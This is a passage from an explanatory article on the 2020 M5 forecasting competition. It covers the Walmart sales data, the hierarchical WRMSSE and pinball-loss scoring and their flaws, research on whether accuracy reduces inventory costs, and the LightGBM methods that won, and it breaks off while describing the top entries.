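# The M5 forecasting competition and the limits of benchmarking forecast methods on a single retailer's sales data

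## What the M5 competition was and what data it used

The M5 was a forecasting competition that ran from March to June 2020. Entrants received more than five years of daily sales records from ten Walmart stores in the United States and had to predict sales for the next 28 days. Spyros Makridakis of the University of Nicosia organised it with Evangelos Spiliotis and Vassilios Assimakopoulos of the National Technical University of Athens. Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete for prizes, hosted it. Machine-learning methods took the leading places, ahead of the statistical methods that many retailers had used for years. How far that result applies outside Walmart depends a good deal on the data and how the organisers ran the test.

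### Forecasting competitions before the M5

A forecasting competition tests rival methods on the same data. The organisers gather many time series, which are values recorded at regular intervals, such as a shop's daily milk sales. They release the early part of every series, hold back the end, and score each entrant's forecasts against what happened. Holding back data matters because a flexible method can reproduce the past almost perfectly and still predict badly. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) likens such competitions to experiments in the hard sciences. The comparison works well for control, since every method is tested on the same series with the same cut-off date and scoring measure, but it is weaker for repetition because a competition usually happens once, on one collection of series.

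Makridakis began the M competitions in 1982. Researchers had compared forecasting methods before, but had produced all the forecasts themselves. *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) counts the 1982 contest as the first because outsiders could submit their own. Six contestants forecast up to 1,001 series, and a simple method, exponential smoothing, beat the more elaborate ARIMA models that statisticians favoured. The M2, which followed 29 series in real time from 1987 to 1989, let forecasters add their own judgement and inside knowledge from companies, but neither helped. In the M3 of 2000, with 3,003 series, another simple method came first. As late as 2018, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, tested popular machine-learning methods on 1,045 of the M3's monthly series and found them less accurate than eight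 statistical ones at every forecast horizon. But in the M4, held the same year with 100,000 series, the top two methods both used machine learning. The winner combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, and the runner-up used machine learning to weight several statistical forecasts. Simple statistical methods still took most of the other high places. Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022), in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, describe "keep methods sophisticatedly simple" as the finding that had guided the field for four decades until the M5 challenged it.

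The M5 also used a different kind of data. The M4's series came from six domains and were mostly unrelated to one another, whereas the M5's all came from one company and some were sums of others. The organisers' stated aim remained as broad as before. The University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page describes it as finding the most appropriate methods for different types of situations.

### The sales records

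Walmart supplied the unit sales of 3,049 products: 1,437 foods, 1,047 household goods and 565 hobby items. These three categories divide into seven departments. Four of the ten stores are in California, three in Texas and three in Wisconsin. The records run daily from 29 January 2011 to 19 June 2016, or 1,969 days. Each product in each store makes one series, for a total of 30,490. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) puts Walmart's range at about 200,000 products and its stores at more than 10,000, which gives some 2 billion combinations of product and store. The M5 covered roughly one in 65,000 of them.

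A manager may want a forecast for one cereal in one shop, all food in Texas, or total sales. The organisers therefore added up the same sales in every way the data allowed, which gave 12 hierarchy levels.

| Level | One series for each | Number of series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total of all products and stores | 1 |
| 2 | State | 3 |
| 3 | Store | 10 |
| 4 | Category | 3 |
| 5 | Department | 7 |
| 6 | Category in a state | 9 |
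| 7 | Department in a state | 21 |
| 8 | Category in a store | 30 |
| 9 | Department in a store | 70 |
| 10 | Product, all stores together | 3,049 |
| 11 | Product in a state | 9,147 |
| 12 | Product in a store | 30,490 |
| All | | 42,840 |

The levels are numbered for convenience and do not form a single hierarchy. For example, a store's total (level 3) is not part of a category's total (level 4). Levels 1 to 9 contain 154 series and levels 10 to 12 contain the other 42,686, but the scoring gave each level the same weight. Every sale counted in levels 1 to 11 is also counted in level 12.

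At the top of this hierarchy, total sales follow a clear weekly pattern, but demand for a single product in a single store is often intermittent, with many days of zero sales. A board game might sell two copies on Monday, none until the following Saturday, and then one. Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, sorted the 30,490 product-store series by the length of the gaps between sales and by how much the amounts vary. They classed 73% as intermittent in the narrow sense (long gaps, fairly steady amounts) and another 17% as "lumpy" (long gaps, uneven amounts). Only about one series in ten sold regularly. Many products went on sale after January 2011, so the average series in the training data, which end in April 2016, is 1,507 days long rather than the full 1,913.

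Entrants also received some information that might explain the sales:

- **Prices.** The files give each product's average price in each store for each week. A blank means that the store did not sell the product that week. According to *M5 Competition data*, the documentation of a software package that carries the dataset, the prices extend through the final 28 days. Entrants thus knew future prices, as a retailer that sets its own prices normally would.
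- **Events.** A calendar marks sporting, cultural, national and religious occasions, among them the Super Bowl, Valentine's Day and Orthodox Easter.
- **Food-benefit days.** SNAP, a federal programme, helps low-income families to buy food, and many states spread the payments over ten days of the month. For each state, the data mark the days on which stores could take SNAP purchases.

The promotions that the organisers list among the explanatory variables are chiefly the SNAP days. The files do not record coupons, multi-buy offers or special displays. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, notes that Walmart relies little on promotions because it keeps its prices constantly low, so the gap probably matters less here than it would at most other chains. The organisers do not list stock levels among the data either, so nobody can tell whether a zero means that no customer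 wanted the product or that the shelf was empty. The organisers also lacked Walmart's storage costs and its losses from missed sales, so they could not convert a gain in accuracy into dollars.

### Ways to forecast thousands of related series

A forecaster with 30,490 series has to decide how many models to build. A local method fits a separate model to each series, so the model for one cereal in one Texas store uses only that store's sales of that cereal. A global method fits one model to many series, which the M5 organisers call cross-learning. Such a model could, for instance, learn from hundreds of snack foods that sales rise before the Super Bowl, and apply the pattern to a snack that has been on the shelf for three months. Ma and Fildes (2021) explain in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition* that pooling is attractive because it gives the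 model more data to learn from and lets it capture patterns that the series share.

The forecaster must also choose a level of aggregation, because forecasts for the parts should add up to the forecast for the whole. There are several ways to make them add up.

- **Bottom-up:** forecast every product in every store, then add. The forecast for Texas is the sum of the forecasts for all products in its three stores.
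- **Top-down:** forecast the total, then split it. A product that made up 0.1% of recent sales gets 0.1% of the predicted total.
- **Middle-out:** forecast a level in between, such as the 70 store-departments, then add upwards for the stores and split downwards for the products.

Another technique, optimal reconciliation, forecasts every series at every level separately and then adjusts the forecasts until they agree. Adding many series together cancels out some of the random noise, which favours top-down forecasting, but it also discards information in the individual series, which favours bottom-up. Ma and Fildes describe three decades of research on the choice between the two as mixed.

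### Rules, timetable and turnout

The M5 had two parallel tracks that used the same data. In the accuracy track, teams forecast one number for each series on each of the 28 days. They submitted forecasts only for level 12, and the organisers summed these to get the other levels, so every entry's forecasts were consistent across levels. A team could still work top-down or middle-out, as long as it split its forecasts down to level 12 before submitting.

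Entrants in the uncertainty track estimated how far sales might differ from the central forecast by supplying a median and four prediction intervals, of 50%, 67%, 95% and 99%. For example, a 95% interval from 2 to 11 units means a 2.5% chance of selling fewer than 2 and a 2.5% chance of selling more than 11. The median and the two ends of each interval give nine quantiles, which *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) evaluates for all 42,840 series.

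The organisers released the data in stages.

| Part | Days | Dates of the sales | When entrants could see the sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1–1,913 | 29 January 2011 – 24 April 2016 | From 3 March 2020 |
| Validation | 1,914–1,941 | 25 April – 22 May 2016 | From 1 June 2020 |
| Test | 1,942–1,969 | 23 May – 19 June 2016 | After the close on 30 June 2020 |

Until the end of May, teams could submit up to five entries a day and immediately see on a public leaderboard how well each had predicted the 28-day validation period. This feedback was useful, but it could tempt teams to keep adjusting a method until it suited those particular 28 days. The organisers thought teams should use the leaderboard to check a method, not to tune it. In June, teams received the validation sales, could refit their models, and submitted forecasts for the test period without any feedback on their accuracy.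 Only one set of forecasts per team counted. If a team did not choose one, the system took the entry with the best validation score.

The organisers picked the test period at random from the roughly six years of records Walmart had provided. They required that more than five years remain for training and that the validation and test periods include at least two special events. The first condition limited the choice to about the last year. The selected test period, which alone determined the final ranking, contains Memorial Day, part of Ramadan and the NBA finals, but not Thanksgiving or Christmas.

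The prizes totalled $100,000, split equally between the two tracks. In the accuracy track, the winner received $25,000, the next four teams received from $10,000 down to $2,000, and the best student team received $5,000. To collect their prizes, winners had to supply their code, though companies with proprietary software could instead supply a detailed description and a working program. The organisers then checked that they could reproduce the forecasts.

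The accuracy track drew 7,092 people in 5,507 teams from 101 countries, compared with 63 participants in the M4. Lokad, a supply-chain software company that entered the uncertainty track, reports that 909 teams took part in it. Many of the accuracy teams were probably trying out the problem rather than competing seriously, since most made only one submission and 2,939 of the 5,507 submitted nothing after the validation phase ended.

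### The benchmarks

The organisers ran 24 standard methods as benchmarks for the entries. They chose methods that are popular, easy to obtain and need little computation, and they published the code.

The crudest is the naive forecast, which repeats the last known day's sales for all 28 days. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the last known week instead, so that every future Saturday gets last Saturday's figure. Simple exponential smoothing is a little more refined. It moves the old forecast part of the way towards the latest sale:

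$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = a\,y_t + (1-a)\,\hat{y}_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the day's sales, $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast for that day, and $a$ is a number that the organisers kept between 0.1 and 0.3. The forecast is an average of all past sales that gives older days progressively less weight.

Croston's method, which dates from 1972, is the usual choice for intermittent demand. It smooths two quantities separately, the size of a sale when one occurs ($\hat{z}$) and the number of days between sales ($\hat{p}$), and divides one by the other:

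$$\hat{y} = \frac{\hat{z}}{\hat{p}}$$

A product that sells two units at a time, about once every five days, gets a forecast of 0.4 units a day. The forecast changes only when a sale occurs, so it stays the same even if the product has stopped selling. One of the benchmark variants corrects this by updating its estimate of the probability of a sale every day.

ES_bu is the most important benchmark in arguments about the M5. For each of the 30,490 product-store series, software tries a family of exponential smoothing models, including ones with a trend or a weekly pattern, and selects one by a statistical criterion that penalises needless complexity. The resulting forecasts are added up to produce forecasts for larger groups, such as whole stores. ES_bu uses no price or calendar data, but it was the most accurate of the 24 benchmarks, and the organisers made it their main standard of comparison.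 The scores below use the M5's accuracy measure, an average error weighted by dollar sales, so lower is better.

| Family | Benchmarks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive; seasonal naive | 1.752; 0.847 |
| Simple averages | Simple exponential smoothing; moving average | 0.969; 0.956 |
| Intermittent demand | Croston's method, three variants of it, and two methods that group days together | 0.955 to 0.961 |
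| Automatic exponential smoothing | ES_bu; top-down; top-down with events and SNAP days | 0.671; 0.720; 0.679 |
| ARIMA | Bottom-up; top-down; top-down with events and SNAP days | 0.908; 0.796; 0.691 |
| Machine learning, local | Neural network; random forest | 0.977; 1.010 |
| Machine learning, global | Neural network; random forest | 0.961; 1.065 |
| Combinations | Four averages of the methods above | 0.682 to 0.953 |

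Although Croston's method is designed for this kind of data, it does worse here than even the seasonal naive forecast because it predicts the same figure for every day of the week. This barely affects its accuracy for single products in single stores, where ES_bu is only 1.2% better. But for total sales, where the weekly pattern dominates, ES_bu is 53% better.

All four machine-learning benchmarks lost badly to ES_bu, including the two global ones. (Ma and Fildes describe every benchmark as local, which overlooks those two.) The four were limited examples of machine learning, since they used 14-day stretches of past sales and had no data on prices or events. Still, their scores show that being global or using machine learning is not enough by itself for a method to beat exponential smoothing on these data.

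## How the M5 scored forecasts, and what the score leaves out

A forecasting competition has to combine many errors into one score per team, and how it does so affects who wins. In the M5's accuracy track, the organisers computed an error for each series, the RMSSE, and took a weighted average of these errors, the WRMSSE. The uncertainty track used the pinball loss.

### The error on one series

RMSSE stands for root mean squared scaled error. For a single series it is

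$$\text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{F}{D}}$$

$$F=\frac{(y_{n+1}-\hat{y}_{n+1})^2+\dots+(y_{n+h}-\hat{y}_{n+h})^2}{h},\qquad D=\frac{(y_2-y_1)^2+\dots+(y_n-y_{n-1})^2}{n-1}$$

Here $y_t$ is the sales on day $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast, $n$ is the number of days in the training data and $h$ is the number of days in the test period, 28. The numerator, $F$, is the forecast's average squared error. The denominator, $D$, is the average squared change in sales from one day to the next in the training data, which is the average squared error of always predicting that tomorrow's sales will equal today's. If a yoghurt's squared daily changes averaged 4 and its forecast's squared errors averaged 3.24, the RMSSE is the square root of 3.24/4, or 0.9.

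The sum in the denominator starts only after a product's first sale. Otherwise, for a product launched in 2014, three years of zeros would shrink the denominator and make every forecast's score worse. The denominator measures errors one day ahead, while the numerator measures errors up to 28 days ahead, so a score of 1 does not quite mean "as good as the naive forecast". This is partly why the naive benchmark scored well above 1.

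When most days have no sales, squaring the errors can change which forecast scores better. Take a product that sells nothing on six days out of ten and five units on each of the other four, with no pattern to tell the days apart. It averages two units a day. A daily forecast of two misses by two units on the days without sales and by three on the others, so its average absolute error is 2.4 units. A forecast of zero is exactly right on six days and misses by five on four, for an average of 2.0, so it scores better on absolute error even though it is useless. The forecast of two scores better on squared error, with an average of 6 compared with 10 for the forecast of zero.

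The median minimises absolute error, while the mean minimises squared error. If a product has more days without sales than with them, its median is zero, so absolute error favours forecasts of zero. Makridakis and colleagues wanted forecasts of average sales, so they chose squared error. In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) found an extreme case of the problem with other measures when they multiplied each method's forecasts by whichever constant gave the lowest error. Under sMAPE, a percentage measure used in the M4, the best constant for single products in single stores was zero for every method.

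Dividing by past changes in sales makes errors comparable between large and small series. An error of 50 units is trivial for the total sales of ten stores but very large for one board game. Percentage errors also allow such comparisons, but they can't be calculated for days without sales because they divide by the day's sales. RMSSE can't be calculated only if a product's sales never changed during training. However, it depends on past changes being a suitable scale for current errors. If a product sold one unit a week for years and then became popular, dividing by its small past changes will inflate its error. Hewamalage and colleagues suspect that such shifts make RMSSE less reliable than measures that scale by sales in the test period.

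### Weighting the series by dollar sales

The overall score is a weighted sum of the 42,840 errors:

$$\text{WRMSSE}=\sum_{i=1}^{42{,}840} w_i\times\text{RMSSE}_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{12}\times\frac{\text{dollar sales of series } i}{\text{total dollar sales}}$$

The M5 weights each product by its share of revenue at a given level, where revenue is units sold times price over the last 28 days of the training data. A product that brought in 0.01% of a level's revenue gets 0.01% of that level's weight.

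The organisers weighted series by dollar sales, arguing that a retailer gains most from good forecasts of the series that bring in the most money. When Makridakis and colleagues compared the top 50 teams by their average rank over all series, without dollar weights, the teams that had finished eighth, tenth and eleventh came out ahead of the winner. They concluded that the winning teams had mostly built their methods around expensive, fast-selling products. That was a sensible response to the rules, but revenue is only a rough guide to what a product is worth to a shop, and the M5 files contain prices but no profit margins.

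### How 154 series carry three quarters of the score

Every dollar of sales appears once in each of the 12 hierarchy levels, so each level gets one twelfth of the total weight, however many series it contains.

Levels 1 to 9 carry nine twelfths, or 75%, of the score's weight but contain only 154 series. The other 42,686 series, which cover individual products, share the remaining 25%. On average, a series in levels 1 to 9 counts about 830 times as much as one in the rest. The single series at level 1 counts as much as all 30,490 product-store series together.

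Scoring totals as well as individual products changes which errors matter. Suppose a method forecasts every product 5% too low. For an item that sells about one unit a day, the shortfall of 0.05 units is small compared with the daily variation in sales, so it hardly affects the item's RMSSE. But because the shortfalls are all in the same direction, they add up, and the forecast for the grand total is also 5% too low. Random errors on individual products largely cancel out in the total, so they have little effect on its score.

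A hypothetical retailer sells two products, one bringing in 80% of revenue and the other 20%. The score has two levels, total sales and individual product sales, each with half the weight.

| Series | Share of the score | RMSSE of method P | RMSSE of method Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Larger product | 40% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Smaller product | 10% | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| **Weighted score** | | **0.72** | **0.695** |

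Method Q wins although it is worse on both products. This can happen if Q tends to overestimate one product when it underestimates the other, so that its errors offset each other in the sum. With the M5's own split of 75% for groups and 25% for products, Q's lead would grow, with a score of 0.548 against 0.61. The M5's runner-up was similarly strong on the totals and weak on single products.

Makridakis and colleagues give two reasons for weighting the levels equally. Total dollar sales are the same at every level, and the M5 did not focus on any particular business decision, so they saw no obvious reason to favour any level. But the organisers chose which levels to include, and equal weighting gives the most weight to whichever part of the hierarchy is divided into the most levels. Levels 4 to 9 all group sales by category or department, some also by state or store. Without those six, the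 three product levels would have made up half the score instead of a quarter. Equal weighting suits a company that wants one system for budgets, warehouses and shelves, but is less useful to a store manager, because level 12, which Kolassa regards as the most important for restocking shops, makes up 8.3% of the score.

Concentrating the weight on so few series also makes the ranking less dependable. Hewamalage and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting the product-store series into two halves of 15,245 each. They ranked the leading teams on each half, calculated the correlation between the two rankings, and averaged it over 76 such splits. A correlation of 1 would mean the teams finished in the same order on both halves, and 0 would mean the two rankings were unrelated.

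| Error measure | Top 5 teams | Top 50 teams |
|---|---|---|
| WRMSSE, as in the M5 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Absolute error with the M5's dollar weights | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Absolute error as a share of sales, levels weighted equally | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| RMSSE with every series weighted equally | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The near-perfect figures in the last row come from counting all 42,840 series equally, which gives the 154 series for large groups practically no influence. Stability is easy to get at the product level but hard for those groups. The M5's combined score, however, was less stable than the score at any single level. Among the top 50 teams, WRMSSE gave correlations of between 0.60 and 0.93 at individual levels and only 0.56 for all 12 together. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest that the levels ranked the teams differently, so small changes in the data could change which levels had the most effect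 on the combined ranking.

The figures for the top five are rough, because a correlation among five teams changes a lot when two of them swap places, and because the real competition had twice as much data as each half. Hewamalage and colleagues expect broad conclusions, such as the strength of methods based on decision trees, to hold, but they distrust the exact order of the leading teams.

Some M5 teams, including those in second and fifth place, multiplied their forecasts by a constant or a set of constants to correct the overall level. To test how much this adjustment could change the rankings, Hewamalage and colleagues gave every method the multiplier that would have suited it best on the test data and ranked the methods again. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.98 for individual products in individual stores, but only 0.62 for total sales. No team could have known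 its ideal multiplier in advance, but a lucky guess could change the rankings far more at the top of the hierarchy than at the bottom.

Giving the top level a small weight seems a possible compromise. In a test with only the top and bottom levels, giving the top level about 5% of the weight kept the ranking of the top 50 nearly as stable as leaving that level out. Even at 5%, total sales would count about 1,500 times as much as an average product in a store.

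### Scoring a range instead of a single number

Entrants in the uncertainty track forecast quantiles, which are levels that sales should stay below with a given probability. Makridakis and colleagues use a probability of 0.5 for the median, 0.25 and 0.75 for the ends of the 50% interval, 0.165 and 0.835 for the 67% interval, 0.025 and 0.975 for the 95% interval, and 0.005 and 0.995 for the 99% interval. The pinball loss for a quantile forecast $q$ at probability $u$, when actual sales are $y$, is

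$$L_u(y,q)=\begin{cases}u\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-u)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

Suppose a team forecasts a 97.5% chance that a shop will sell at most 11 units. If the shop sells 13, the loss is 0.975 × 2 = 1.95. If it sells 9, the loss is 0.025 × 2 = 0.05. The loss is therefore 39 times as large when sales are two units above 11 as when they are two units below.

These unequal penalties give teams a reason to report what they expect. Raising the forecast by one unit adds $1-u$ to the loss on days when sales fall below it and subtracts $u$ on days when sales exceed it. The two effects balance when sales fall below the forecast on a share $u$ of days, which is the definition of the quantile. A team that widens its intervals for safety or narrows them to look precise will score worse in the long run. At $u=0.5$ the pinball loss is half the absolute error, so zero is often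 the best median forecast for a slow-selling product, even though it is a poor forecast of average sales.

The rest of the calculation resembles the WRMSSE. The weighted scaled pinball loss (WSPL) divides each series' pinball loss by that series' average absolute day-to-day change since its first sale, averages the results over the nine quantiles, and takes a weighted sum over the series (*Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees*, 2023).

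Quantiles are more useful than averages for deciding how much a shop should order. If a missed sale costs five times as much as a leftover unit, the cheapest order is the 83.3% quantile of demand (5/(5 + 1)), which is very close to one of the nine quantiles scored in the M5. The pinball loss at that quantile is then proportional to the shop's cost. But this holds only for goods like fresh bread, which the shop orders every day and cannot keep overnight. Most goods keep for longer, and each order has to last until the next delivery, so the shop needs a forecast of total demand over several days. The M5 did not score such forecasts, and they can't be obtained by adding up daily quantiles. The sum of seven daily 97.5% quantiles, for example, would usually be higher than the 97.5% quantile for the week, because seven exceptionally busy days rarely come together. The M5 also left out the 95% quantile,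 which a shop would want if it were willing to run out on one day in twenty.

### Whether accurate forecasts save money

Shops forecast sales so that they can hold enough stock without holding too much, but competitions rarely test how well forecasts help them do this. Petropoulos, Wang and Disney (2019), in *The inventory performance of forecasting methods*, had already complained that competitions measured only accuracy and bias, not usefulness, and used the M3's monthly industry series to study stock control. The M5 still scored only accuracy. It also compared forecasts with sales, although shops need to know demand, so a forecast of zero for an out-of-stock product was scored as perfect regardless of how many customers had wanted it.

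Makridakis and colleagues nevertheless write that retail and logistics companies could benefit substantially from the winning methods because "small improvements in accuracy lead to considerable inventory reductions", and they cite earlier research in support.

Kolassa, who works for the software company SAP, checked those citations and found that none applied to the daily restocking of a supermarket. One study looked at the monthly sales of an entire pharmaceutical company. Another was about aviation spare parts, which typically cost far more than groceries. A third used cost and delivery assumptions that Kolassa calls very unrealistic for retail. In Kolassa's experience, better retail forecasts have surprisingly little effect on stock.

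A more accurate forecast does not always change what a shop orders, partly because shops often cannot order single units. Suppose a product sells three units in a week. A forecast of four is more accurate than a forecast of six, but if the product comes in packs of eight and the shelf is empty, the shop orders one pack either way. If six units are still on the shelf, it orders nothing either way.

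Kolassa knew of no published data on pack sizes and so supplied figures for 929 products at one European retailer. The retailer could order only 168 of them (18%) singly. It had to buy 381 in packs of 12 and 159 in packs of 6, and the largest pack held 100. Kolassa compared these pack sizes with 97.5% quantile forecasts from six simple methods run on the M5 data. Depending on the method, between 73% and 90% of the forecasts were no higher than six units, and at least 88% were no higher than 12, so a single pack of 6 or 12 would usually cover even an unusually busy day.

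Kolassa's reading of the citations is convincing, and it leaves the organisers' claim without direct support. The argument from pack sizes is weaker. The pack sizes come from a different retailer, and Walmart's are unknown. Differences between forecasts can also still matter when goods are ordered in packs. With five units on the shelf in the example above, a forecast of four triggers no order, while a forecast of six brings in eight more units. Most small improvements in a forecast don't change the order, but a few change it by a whole pack, so the net effect has to be measured by simulation or experiment. Kolassa asks for simulations that use real pack sizes and delivery schedules. Kolassa also makes an exception to the pack-size argument for promotions, when a shop may order many packs at once.

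Several researchers have since simulated stock control with M5 sales. The M5 files contain neither pack sizes nor delivery schedules, so researchers must assume or ignore them. Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, simulated shops that regularly top up their stock to a target level, and counted the costs of holding goods, placing orders and losing sales. Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost about as much as losing sales, or more. When lost sales cost more, the most accurate method was not always the best choice, especially for products with intermittent demand and for shops that reorder often and receive deliveries quickly. Those conditions sound much like a supermarket's, and nine in ten of the M5's product-store series have long gaps between sales. Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos helped organise the M5, and this later work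 considerably qualifies the claim they made in 2020.

The M5's uncertainty track scored forecasts of quantiles. *Product sales probabilistic forecasting* (2021) reports that, on M5 data, fairly simple and fast estimates of quantiles from past data led to better inventory performance than more sophisticated methods that need heavy computation.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026) found a closer link between accuracy and cost. They forecast sales in one California food department one day ahead with seven models, including two kinds of neural network, the LSTM and the temporal CNN. In their simulation, the shop orders exactly the forecast amount each day. A leftover unit costs 1 and a missing unit costs 5.

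| Model | Typical error (root mean square, units) | Average daily cost | Share of demand met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2.909 | 4.521 | 53.4% |
| Exponential smoothing with a weekly pattern | 2.677 | 4.182 | 58.3% |
| ARIMA | 2.636 | 4.258 | 57.2% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 2.294 | 3.839 | 60.6% |
| LSTM | 2.207 | 3.704 | 62.0% |
| Temporal CNN | 2.260 | 3.674 | 63.2% |

Costs generally fall as errors fall. But the temporal CNN had the lowest cost even though the LSTM had the smallest error, and exponential smoothing was cheaper than ARIMA, which was more accurate. In both cases the cheaper model met more of the demand, which saves money when shortages are expensive. When Marik and colleagues cut the cost of a missing unit from 5 to 2, the LSTM became the cheapest.

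The simulation is too simple to settle the dispute. A real shop that left more than a third of demand unmet would soon change its ordering rule. The simulated shop runs short because it orders only the expected amount, whereas a real one would add safety stock. The simulated shop can also order any quantity every day, which removes the obstacle Kolassa pointed out.

The relationship between accuracy and service also depends on the kind of demand. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, ranked 38 forecasting methods by accuracy and again by how often the resulting stock fully covered a period's demand. On monthly sales of 250 M5 products, the two rankings had a weak positive correlation (+0.36). On a logistics company's spare parts, where 70% of months had no demand, the correlation was −0.58, so the more accurate methods tended to give worse service.

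RMSSE penalizes a forecast that is two units too high as much as one that is two units too low, so it doesn't measure whether a method tends to forecast too much or too little. On the spare parts, the most accurate methods often forecast too little, which caused shortages, while Croston's method, which ranked 35th for accuracy, forecast too much. When Chin and colleagues replayed 20,330 real orders, Croston's method let the company fill 86% of them completely, compared with 54% for TimesFM, a large pretrained model that ranked eighth for accuracy. But Croston's method also needed nearly four times as much stock.

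Some of that gap reflects the ordering rule, because all 38 methods used the same formula for safety stock. When Chin and colleagues let each method use the safety stock that minimised its own costs, the correlation between accuracy and the share of orders filled weakened from −0.56 to −0.28, which can't be reliably distinguished from zero with only 38 methods. In a simulation using M5 sales, Theodorou and Spiliotis (2023), in *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?*, found that more accurate forecasts generally lowered inventory costs, but that improving the rule for when and how much to order could save even more.

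## Which methods won, and by how much

YeonJun In won the accuracy track with a weighted error of 0.520, which was 22.4% lower than the 0.671 scored by ES_bu, the strongest of the organisers' simple benchmarks. The University of Nicosia's *M5 conference* page describes In as a senior undergraduate at Kyung Hee University in South Korea. Four of the top five entries relied on LightGBM, free Microsoft software that builds gradient-boosted decision trees. The third-placed team used neural networks.

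### How boosted trees forecast sales

Boosted trees predict one number from a list of others, and nothing in them is specific to time series. A forecaster who wants to use them must first turn the sales records into a table. Each row is one product in one store on one day. The target, which is the column to predict, holds the units sold that day. The remaining columns are the features, and they hold things the forecaster will know before the day arrives. Three rows for a cereal in a Texas store might look like this, with invented prices and sales:

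| Day | Price | SNAP day | Average daily sales, four to eight weeks earlier | Units sold (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 1 April 2016 | $3.00 | Yes | 2.1 | 4 |
| Saturday 2 April 2016 | $3.00 | No | 2.1 | 2 |
| Sunday 3 April 2016 | $3.00 | Yes | 2.2 | 5 |

The M5's training data make about 46 million such rows. A model trained on the rows of many products is a global method, since it uses the same trees to forecast cereals and shampoos. The software ignores the order of the rows, so any information about the past has to be in a column. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (Nasios and Vogklis, 2023) describes the entries that came 21st in the accuracy track and third in the uncertainty track. Nasios and Vogklis built about 80 features. Some identify the product and store, and others mark events and SNAP days. Others describe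 the product's price history in that store, including its highest, lowest and average price. The rest summarise past sales on single days and over longer periods.

A decision tree sorts the rows into groups with a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. One test might separate products that recently sold more than two units a day from the rest, and the next might separate weekends from weekdays. Each final group is called a leaf, and every row in a leaf gets the same prediction.

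A single tree forecasts crudely, so boosting adds up many trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. In the simplest version, the model starts by predicting the overall average for every row, say one unit. Suppose sales in one leaf of the first tree averaged three units, two more than predicted. The software adds only a fraction of that difference. If the fraction, called the learning rate, is 0.1, the prediction for those rows rises from 1 to 1.2. The software then fits a second tree to the remaining errors, possibly grouping the rows differently, and repeats the process. Small steps make the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. One of Nasios and Vogklis's models had a learning rate of 0.03 and 1,300 trees, with up to 2,047 leaves per tree. They required at least 4,095 rows in each leaf, so that a few unusual days could not determine a prediction.

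Trees can find effects of feature combinations that nobody specified, such as sales rising before the Super Bowl for snacks but not for shampoo. They are weaker at trends because their predictions come from averages of sales in the training data, which makes it hard to forecast growth beyond those levels.

### Days without sales

The forecaster also has to choose a loss function, the formula for how bad an error is, which the software tries to minimise during training. About 68% of the daily product-store figures in the M5 training data are zero. Many of the leading entrants, including the winner, dealt with this by using the Tweedie loss. For one row with sales $y$ and forecast $\hat{y}$, it is

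$$L(y,\hat{y})=-\,y\,\frac{\hat{y}^{\,1-p}}{1-p}+\frac{\hat{y}^{\,2-p}}{2-p},\qquad 1<p<2$$

The formula is easier to understand from its slope, which is how fast the loss changes as the forecast changes:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}}=\frac{\hat{y}-y}{\hat{y}^{\,p}}$$

For a group of rows with the same forecast, the slopes of the Tweedie loss sum to zero when the forecast equals the group's average sales. The Tweedie loss therefore favours forecasts of the mean, as squared error does, and such forecasts do well on the M5's accuracy score. Unlike squared error, the Tweedie loss has a slope that divides the error by $\hat{y}^{\,p}$. With $p=1.5$, a one-unit error has a slope 64 times as steep at a forecast of 0.25 units as at a forecast of 4 units. Under squared error the two slopes would be equal, and fast sellers would dominate the training because their errors are larger.

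The Tweedie loss corresponds to a distribution with a spike at zero, a long tail of high values, and a variance that grows with the mean. Many entrants used the simpler Poisson loss, which assumes the variance equals the mean. Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, plotted the mean and variance of all 30,490 product-store series and found that the variance was clearly larger in almost every one. The Tweedie loss allows for this extra variation but applies one fixed dispersion setting to every product, store and date, which Ziel considers unrealistic. The choice of loss can't have been decisive, though, because the fifth-placed entry used Poisson.

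### Forecasting four weeks ahead

A model that uses the previous day's sales as an input has the actual figure for only the first of the 28 test days. Recursive forecasting uses the model's own forecasts for the rest. The model predicts sales for 23 May, then uses that prediction as if it were actual sales to predict 24 May, and so on to 19 June. This makes use of the latest sales, but an error on the first day can affect all the later forecasts.

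Direct forecasting uses only sales already known when the forecast is made. If a single model covers all 28 days, its sales features must be at least 28 days old, even for predicting tomorrow's sales. Errors in one day's forecast therefore don't carry over into later ones, but the model leaves out the most recent four weeks of sales. Nasios and Vogklis found the recursive method better than predicting all 28 days at once. In the winner's own tests, recursive models were more accurate on average but less consistent, so the winning entry used both methods.

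### The five leading entries

Makridakis and colleagues describe the top five methods. YeonJun In trained a separate LightGBM model for each of the ten stores, each of the 30 store-category combinations, and each of the 70 store-department combinations. Each of these 110 models had a recursive and a direct version, for a total of 220.

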